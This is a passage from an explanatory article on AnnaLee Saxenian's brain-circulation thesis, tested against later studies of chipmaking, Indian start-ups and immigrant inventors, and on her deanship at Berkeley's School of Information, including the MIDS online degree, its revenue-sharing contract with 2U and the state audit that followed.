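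Recent research on chipmaking supports the general idea that know-how crosses borders through relationships, but it does not single out migrants. In *How Knowledge Crosses Borders*, Goldberg, Juhász and colleagues (2026) studied how manufacturers learn from production experience in other countries. They used 17,089 survey responses about purchases of silicon wafers between 2004 and 2019, according to Nordqvist (2026) in *Chipmaking expertise crosses borders through suppliers, engineers and investment*. In their model, a substantial part of learning comes from experience abroad, particularly in countries that adopt a technology late. A supplier of chipmaking machines, for example, can apply what it learns from problems in one customer's factory to another's. Know-how also spreads through engineers who move and through foreign investment.

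*Industrial Policy in the Global Semiconductor Sector*, by Goldberg, Juhász, Thurk and others, found that state support had also been vital to the industry's growth. None of this contradicts Saxenian's description of Hsinchu, which included ITRI and the links between firms. But it does mean that migrants were one channel among several, and nobody has measured how large that channel was.

Studies of individual companies come closer to testing her argument. Several found that Chinese firms with returnee founders exported more or performed better than those with local founders. But Chinese governments gave returnees grants, cheap rent and their own business parks, which may explain some of the difference. India treated returnee and local founders much the same, so the comparison is fairer there.

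### India's homegrown start-ups

In February 2026, Bloomberg's *Silicon Valley Wisdom Upended by India Founders, New Study Shows* reported that India's homegrown entrepreneurs "fare better over the long run" than returnees. The study was *The Indian Returnee Paradox*, in which Saxenian helped test her own thesis. It covered 596 high-tech start-ups founded in India between 2016 and 2023. Of these, 201 counted as returnee start-ups because at least one founder had spent a year or more abroad, and 180 of those had a founder who had been away for two years or more. The other 395 had only domestic founders.

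| Measure, 2023 | Founder abroad two years or more | Domestic founders only |
|---|---|---|
| Median funding raised | $441,439 | $112,700 |
| Average funding raised | $4.1 million | $5.0 million |
| Median annual revenue | $92,515 | $43,720 |
| Average annual revenue | $0.7 million | $5.4 million |
| Closed | 3.9% | 12.2% |
| Valued at $1 billion or more | 0 | 3 |

The median returnee start-up raised almost four times as much money as the median domestic one and earned about twice as much. Returnee start-ups were also less likely to close. Domestic start-ups had higher averages because they included the biggest successes, a few very large companies that pulled the averages up. Bloomberg's summary therefore goes too far, and so does the study's own abstract, which says that domestic teams are more strongly associated with higher funding, valuation and revenue. "Over the long run" is also too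 strong a phrase for companies that were at most about seven years old.

Even the evidence from the biggest successes is thin. If chance alone had determined which three of the 596 companies reached a billion dollars, all three would have had domestic founders about 29 per cent of the time. The study is also correlational, as the paper says. Returnees may have done better in the middle of the range because investors trusted a foreign degree, or because people who can afford to study abroad have richer friends. The study counted a company as a returnee start-up if even one founder had foreign experience, so many of the returnee teams may have been mixed.

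The study does show that Indians no longer need to have lived abroad to build a very large technology company. Wadhwa and Saxenian's team suggests that local founders understood Indian consumers better and had taken the best opportunities in shopping, payments and food delivery before many returnees arrived. Returnees were more prominent in business software, where knowledge of foreign customers helps. This fits a modest version of the argument in *The New Argonauts*, in which returnees matter most while a region is catching up and less once local people have learned the same methods from investors, colleagues and earlier start-ups.

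Migrants can also help their home country without going back. *Brain Drain or Capital Gain?*, a study of venture capital, found that American firms that backed Indian immigrant founders in the United States later invested more in start-ups in the Indian regions those founders came from. The effect appeared only with first-generation immigrants, who had their own contacts in India, and not with later generations of Indian descent. This is some of the best evidence for brain circulation because it links investment in specific regions to individual migrants.

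### What immigrant inventors add

Researchers now have stronger evidence for the American side of the exchange than Saxenian had in 1999. *The Contribution of High-Skilled Immigrants to Innovation in the United States* (Bernstein, Diamond and colleagues, 2022), a working paper forthcoming in the *American Economic Review*, links patents to a database of more than 230 million people with partial Social Security numbers. The first five digits show roughly when the government issued a number. Most people born in the United States get theirs when young, so someone who received one as an adult was probably an immigrant. This method is more reliable than using surnames, though it misses people who immigrated as children.

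Immigrants were 16 per cent of inventors but produced 23 per cent of patents. They also accounted for about 25 per cent of the patents' market value, according to the NBER research summary *The Effects of High-Skilled Immigration*. Bernstein and colleagues studied how much inventors helped their collaborators by looking at what happened after one died early. If the surviving collaborators then produced less, the dead inventor had probably been making them more productive. They found that this effect was larger for immigrants than for natives. In the 2022 version of their paper, immigrants account for 36 per cent of American innovation, counting both their own patents and their help to others.

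These inventors also drew more on foreign technology and worked more often with people abroad, much as Saxenian's interviewees did. But the paper measures what the United States gained, so it cannot show whether the inventors' home countries gained too. The American figures could be the same even if those countries had permanently lost their best inventors.

### Visas and technology controls

Circulation depends on people being able to enter the United States, work there and keep doing business at home. In September 2025, President Trump imposed a $100,000 fee on new petitions for H-1B visas, the main temporary visa for skilled workers. The fee was initially set for a year and applied to people outside the country. Guidance the following month exempted foreign students already in the United States who changed to the visa there, so the route most of the engineers Saxenian studied had taken,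 through an American graduate school, remained open.

Tighter immigration rules could send more engineers home, but India or Taiwan may gain less than it seems, because engineers who never work in the Valley will not have the contacts that made earlier returnees useful. The venture capital study supports this, since it found that American money followed first-generation founders and not their descendants. If fewer new founders arrive, these links will probably weaken as the present generation retires.

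The controls on technology for China affect circulation more directly. In October 2022, the United States barred its citizens and permanent residents from helping Chinese factories make advanced chips unless they had a licence. An engineer who had become an American citizen in the Valley and then gone back to China to work at such a factory had to get a licence, leave the job or give up his citizenship. Saxenian had seen experience in both countries as an advantage, but rules like these made it a legal problem.

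It is less clear how much the controls will hold China back. Goldberg and Juhász's team argue that cutting off foreign relationships can slow a country's attempt to catch up. Alfaro, Chen and Javorcik (2026), reviewing research on multinational companies, found that controls also provoke responses that offset them, such as a shift in what companies try to invent. They distinguish knowledge that can be written down from knowledge that stays in people's heads or in a company's routines. Governments cannot control all of these equally well, since blocking the sale of a machine does not remove what an engineer has already learned.

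The United States now needs some of this know-how itself. When TSMC built its first advanced chip factory in Arizona, it brought experienced engineers from Taiwan to install the equipment and train the Americans. Strict visa rules would also make it harder to bring in such engineers.

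## What did she change as dean of the School of Information?

Saxenian became dean in 2004, two years before *The New Argonauts* came out. The school was small and fairly new, though Berkeley had taught library science since 1918. Xconomy's *UC Berkeley Pioneers an Online Master’s Degree in Data Science*, based on a 2013 interview with her, explains that the school grew out of the old library school in 1994. Three years later it started a two-year master's degree in information management and systems for future IT managers and user interface designers.

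During her deanship the school dropped "Management and Systems" from its name and became the School of Information. It also grew. WIA Report's *Four Women Who Are Leaving Their High-Level Posts at Colleges and Universities* (2018) credits her with doubling the size of the faculty and the PhD programme, but gives no numbers. An undated description, stats.video's *Berkeley School of Information*, calls it Berkeley's smallest school, with roughly 100 graduate students and 13 faculty members. It mentions only one master's degree, so it must be older than the online degrees. By October 2013, Xconomy counted 150 students and 18 faculty members, so the school was probably growing before the online degrees brought in any money.

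Saxenian could not have made these changes alone. A dean can argue for new posts and find money for them, but at the University of California (UC) the Academic Senate, which represents the faculty, approves courses, sets degree requirements and advises on appointments. Her own role is clearest in the decision to teach online with a private company's help, a decision she was still defending publicly four years after she stepped down.

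### An online degree in data science

In July 2013, the UC Berkeley School of Information (2013) announced the Master of Information and Data Science (MIDS), calling it the country's first fully online degree of that kind. The claim was narrow, since it used the exact name of Berkeley's own degree, and students still had to spend a week on campus. Berkeley already taught two other degrees mainly online, in public health and integrated circuits. According to Saxenian, MIDS was the first to involve an outside education technology company.

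Saxenian publicly argued for the degree by saying that employers could not find enough people to make sense of their data. The announcement cited a 2011 forecast by the consultancy McKinsey that by 2018 the United States might be short of up to 190,000 people with the right analytical skills. She told Xconomy that graduates could work in almost any field, including banks, crime-fighting agencies and non-profits, because most organisations had data they had not analysed well. She also thought a school of information ought to be learning about online education. *That Fancy University Course* (2022), by Bannon and Smith of *The Wall Street Journal*, quoted her giving a financial reason: "The university was saying to us, you need to generate your own revenue."

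The school designed MIDS for working people, many of them in IT, who might need to study part-time. Saxenian expected some to be mid-career professionals abroad who could not come to Berkeley. In the announcement she called the degree ideal for people likely to work on "globally distributed teams", as many of the engineers in *The New Argonauts* did.

The 27-unit course covered research design, statistics, machine learning, data storage, data visualization, and privacy and ethics. Students went through recorded lectures and case studies in their own time, then met their professor and classmates live by video. The school limited each class to 15 to 20 students. Saxenian later said this format allowed more hands-on work than a classroom did, but the remark appears on a promotional page, 2U's *University of California, Berkeley*, which gives no evidence for it.

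Small classes also made the degree expensive to expand. A recorded course can take a hundred more students at little extra cost, but live classes of 20 need more teachers as enrolment grows. With 500 students each taking one class at a time, the school would need at least 25 classes. The faculty who designed the courses would teach at first, but if the programme grew, Saxenian expected them to train other instructors, such as working data scientists, postdoctoral researchers and the programme's own graduates.

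The first class, of at most 30 students, started in January 2014. The school celebrated its first 23 MIDS graduates in May 2015 (UC Berkeley School of Information, 2015). They averaged ten years of work experience, in fields as different as astronomy and economics, and some already had law degrees or doctorates. All 23 came from eight American states, so the first class lacked the international reach Saxenian had hoped for.

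The whole degree cost about $60,000 at the start and more than $76,000 by 2022. Saxenian responded to worries about the price by saying that most data scientists would earn good money. She hoped growth would pay for fellowships for students who wanted to work in lower-paid fields.

### The contract with 2U

In 2013, the school signed a 15-year contract with 2U, an online program manager. Such firms market and support universities' online courses, often for a share of tuition. 2U provided the online classroom, student support and marketing for MIDS.

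Bannon and Smith reported that 2U lent the school $300,000 to get started. The California State Auditor's *University of California* (2024), a review of UC's dealings with companies like 2U, describes an advance of $25,000 a month during the first year. That advance totals $300,000 over twelve months, so it is almost certainly the same money as the loan.

In return, 2U took a share of the tuition. A full-time-equivalent student paid roughly $63,000, and for the first 499 such students in a fiscal year $39,000 of that went to 2U, which left Berkeley with about $24,000 each, or 38 per cent. 2U's share was slightly smaller for any students beyond the 499th. With exactly 499 students, the division would be:

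- 2U: 499 × $39,000 = about $19.5 million
- Berkeley: 499 × $24,000 = about $12.0 million

These sums are illustrative, because enrolment varied from year to year. Neither share was all profit. Berkeley had to pay its teachers, and it used some of the money to subsidise the school's other programmes, which could not charge as much. 2U spent about half its revenue across all its business on sales and marketing. If MIDS was typical, the company would have spent nearly $10 million a year finding students when enrolment was 499, not much less than Berkeley received for teaching them.

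In a separate deal, 2U agreed to pay Berkeley $4.2 million for the right to market a similar degree at Southern Methodist University in Dallas to applicants whom Berkeley turned down or who chose not to enrol. Berkeley would have needed about 175 full-price MIDS students to earn as much from tuition.

Some of Saxenian's colleagues could not believe that the school had agreed to these terms. She told them that "a small share of a growing pie is better than no share". That is a good argument if the school could not have launched the degree alone. The dean of Berkeley's Graduate Division told the California State Auditor that the company's upfront investment had made the launch feasible, and officials at two other UC campuses made similar points about their own online degrees. MIDS had to support itself from tuition, so the school could not count on the campus to cover early losses.

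But the $300,000 advance equals only Berkeley's share of the tuition from about 13 students, which seems small for 15 years of revenue sharing. 2U says the advance was a minor part of what it risked. In *5 Ways Revenue Sharing Drives Access, Innovation, and Quality Outcomes*, an article on the company's website, Hermalyn (2023) put its average investment at $5 million per online degree before it recovered anything. If 2U spent that much on MIDS, it would have needed its share of the tuition from about 128 students to get the money back, even without counting its running costs. 2U is an interested party, and the figure is an average. Still, Bannon and Smith found that the company had not made an annual profit since it went public in 2014, despite deals like this one.

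The length of the contract is harder to defend than the split. The school most needed 2U's money and expertise in the first few years, when nobody knew whether enough students would enroll. Once the degree had a reputation and graduates who could recommend it, Berkeley might have been able to recruit students more cheaply, but the contract ran until about 2028.

Saxenian still supported the arrangement in 2023, and wrote in favor of it while the US Department of Education was reviewing the rules on revenue sharing. Hermalyn quotes her as saying that 2U had let the school concentrate on "what it does best", meaning developing courses, overseeing faculty and teaching.

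### A second degree

Saxenian's school used 2U again for its next online degree, the Master of Information and Cybersecurity (MICS), which the two announced in November 2016 (2U, 2016). They developed it with Berkeley's College of Engineering and Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity.

Campus Technology's *Berkeley Launches Online Master of Information and Cybersecurity* (2016) lists cryptography, secure programming and network security among the degree's subjects, along with business models, law, ethics and national security. Saxenian explained in PortSwigger's *Master’s program established to help train the next generation of OpSec professionals* that she wanted students to learn the core technical skills and also to understand the business, political and legal setting in which people use them. MIDS has a similar mixture of technical and social subjects, which fits Saxenian's background as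 a social scientist.

The first cybersecurity students began in May 2018, about a year before she stepped down, so her successors have overseen the programme for most of its existence.

### What the state auditor found

Federal law bars universities whose students receive federal aid from paying recruiters according to how many students they sign up. Lawmakers wanted to stop recruiters from pressuring people into unsuitable courses. Giving a recruiting company a share of tuition is similar to such a payment, since the company earns more when it recruits more students. But in 2011 the Department of Education allowed revenue sharing if recruitment was only one of a bundle of services, and the business of companies like 2U depends on this exception.

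In early 2023, California legislators asked for an audit of UC's use of these companies. Their letter to the Joint Legislative Audit Committee (2023) repeated the *Journal*'s figures for MIDS but left out the words "full-time-equivalent", which matter for a part-time degree because two half-time students count as one full-time student. It also repeated complaints from students elsewhere who had thought a university was teaching them when it was actually 2U.

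For a June 2024 report, the California State Auditor's staff examined 30 contracts at five campuses and contacted course representatives while posing as prospective students. Their main criticisms concerned extension courses, which are continuing education courses open to the public without an admissions process. Private companies supplied the instructors for many of these courses, and the campuses did not always make this clear or check the instructors properly. Some marketing was also misleading. For example, Berkeley's extension unit advertised a digital marketing course with a job forecast that it attributed to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, which does not publish one for that occupation.

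None of this applied to MIDS, because in all ten of the graduate contracts UC faculty developed the curriculum and taught the courses, while the companies provided support. Phil Hill, an education technology analyst, had stressed this difference between degrees and short courses in On EdTech's *Clarification on 2U and Its Role as a Target*. He thought the *Journal* article had focused too much on 2U, when the important questions were about short courses across the whole industry. The article's account of hard selling also may not apply to Berkeley. Former 2U recruiters said the company expected them to make 70 to 100 calls on most days, which 2U denied, but the recruiters named in the article had worked on other universities' degrees.

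The auditor's warning about revenue sharing is more relevant. The auditor said it could encourage companies to use recruiting practices that were not in students' interests. The worst examples were intensive short courses in which the company handled both enrolment and teaching, and a UCLA health administration degree for which the company received a bonus if it reached tuition targets. The danger is smaller with MIDS because Berkeley decides whom to admit, so 2U cannot fill places with unsuitable students, though it still gains from every extra student. Berkeley's graduate contracts referred to the federal ban on paying recruiters by results, but did not provide for checking that the companies obeyed it.

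The five campuses had used competitive bidding for only one of the 30 contracts. They argued that bidding rules covered spending, whereas these deals brought money in. The auditor accepted this as reasonable. Berkeley began requiring bidding for revenue-sharing deals in September 2022, three years after Saxenian left the deanship.

By June 2025, Berkeley had done everything the auditor asked of it, according to the California State Auditor's follow-up, *Recommendations*. It now has to disclose such partnerships on its course websites and review those sites every year. The auditor also wanted UC's central office to discourage revenue sharing for graduate degrees, as it already did for undergraduate ones. The office refused and kept the exceptions that federal law allows, so UC policy still permits contracts like the one for MIDS.

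### MIDS after 2U's bankruptcy

2U filed for bankruptcy in July 2024. Higher Ed Dive reported that 2U's restructuring plan would turn about $527 million of debt into ownership of the reorganised company. In September, 2U (2024) announced that it had emerged from bankruptcy as a private firm. It had promised that the bankruptcy would not disrupt any courses.

MIDS survived, and in 2026 edX, 2U's online course platform, was still advertising the degree, with entry in January, May and September and a usual length of two years. Students now learn to train and use large language models, and they can attend the in-person week in Berkeley or elsewhere. 2U still helps with marketing and recruitment and answers students' first questions, while Berkeley handles teaching, grading and admissions. The school has also added a route for people who have just finished an undergraduate degree at Berkeley,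 a younger group than the mid-career workers Saxenian had in mind.

The size of the programme is less certain. *Program in Information and Data Science*, an entry in Peterson's university guide, lists 1,023 applicants and 172 enrolled students, without giving the year or specifying whether the 172 are all the students or only the new ones. The enrolment figure is therefore not reliable for 2026 and cannot show how close MIDS has come to the 499 students in the contract.

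The original contract should have about two years left. 2U's continuing role suggests that it is still in force, or that the two sides have replaced it with a similar arrangement, but it is unclear how they now divide tuition. New America's *2U’s Bankruptcy Signals Urgent Need for Federal Action* pointed out that a private 2U would no longer have to publish its accounts. But Berkeley is a public university, so anyone can request the current contract under California's public records law.
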